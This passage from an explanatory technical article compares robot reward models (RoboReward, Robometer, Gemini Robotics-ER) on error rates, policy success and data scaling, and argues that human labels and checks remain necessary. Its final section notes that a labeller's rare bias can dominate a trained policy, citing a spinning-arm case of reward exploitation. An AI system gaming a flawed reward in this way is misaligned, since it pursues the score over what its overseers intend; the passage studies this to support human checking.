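On this test set, the larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error of 22 models, at 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google built for robotics, averaged 0.91. Errors varied widely between robots and scenes. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, averaged 0.40 on one collection of recordings and 1.49 on another. The general-purpose models in these tests date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

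Lee and colleagues then used three sources of reward to improve a real robot arm's policy on two new tasks. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

In their simulations, a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policies trained on it. Tien and colleagues found held-out accuracy much less useful, perhaps because their rewards were all highly accurate on the recorded behaviour, while the reward models in these simulations ranged from untrained to fully trained. The choice of held-out data also matters. When Lee and colleagues left out the artificial failures, their smaller model's error hardly changed on one robot's recordings (from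 0.81 to 0.80), but it rose from 0.85 to 1.45 over the whole test set.

### Accuracy and the amount of data

No published curve shows how the accuracy of a general robot reward model grows with its data. The closest substitute is a comparison of different models on Robometer's new scenes, which includes two competing models, VLAC and Robo-Dopamine. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes VLAC as a single model that both chooses actions and judges progress, and Robo-Dopamine as a model that estimates progress step by step from several camera views.

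| Reward model | Training recordings | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, larger model | 45,000 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward, smaller model | 45,000 | 0.50 |
| Robometer's method on RoboReward's data | 45,000 | 0.55 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 100,000 | 0.45 |
| VLAC | 300,000 | 0.08 |
| Robometer | 1,059,000 | 0.64 |

Robo-Dopamine was at a disadvantage because it normally also receives a picture of the goal. Even allowing for that, the scores in the table do not rise steadily with the number of recordings. The fairest comparison is between the two versions of Robometer's method, where the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from about 78% to 82% with about 23 times as many recordings. The kind of data may explain much of that rise. Without recordings of failed attempts, the large dataset gave a score of 0.54, no better than RoboReward's 45,000 examples, which include failures.

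*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a curve for language models, which grows slowly, as √(log n), where n is the number of comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry noise does not change the best achievable growth rate, which fits the earlier example of independent slips. But the same reward model also scored the results, so any bias it had was treated as correct.

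### Human answers that remain necessary

An AI labeller judges from the instruction and the images. If a person also wants the robot to move quietly or keep away from a sleeping cat, somebody has to include that in the instruction or answer comparisons about it. Robometer also has no information about contact forces or how firmly the gripper holds an object, so it may rank a crushing grip as highly as a gentle one until the damage is visible. The Robometer paper notes that the model isn't trained to recognise safety-critical states.

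Unfamiliar kinds of failure also require new data. On RoboFAC, a collection of 11,000 recordings of successful and failed attempts, Robometer's Kendall correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after extra training on the collection. The labels in RoboFAC mark success or failure, so people can supply them without comparing pairs.

Finding the labeller's errors also requires people, although some checks are automatic. Swapping the two images should swap the answer, and Ovis2 failed this test on at least 87% of the window-opening pairs. Rewording the instruction should not change the answer. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models can give one trajectory contradictory rewards when the wording changes. A labeller should also prefer a recording of a finished task to the same recording cut off halfway. However, a labeller that always favours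 images in which the handle is held could be wrong and still pass the first two checks, because neither image order nor wording changes its preference.

That kind of mistake can be found only by comparing the labeller's answers with human answers or with a measured outcome, such as how far the drawer opened. If a labeller is 80% accurate, checking it against human answers to 200 random comparisons gives an estimate of its accuracy with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. But such a sample can miss a rare bias, which can still dominate the trained policy's behaviour, as with the spinning arm. If the favoured behaviour appears in 30% of the policy's highest-scoring segments, a person who looks at 20 random ones will almost certainly see it.
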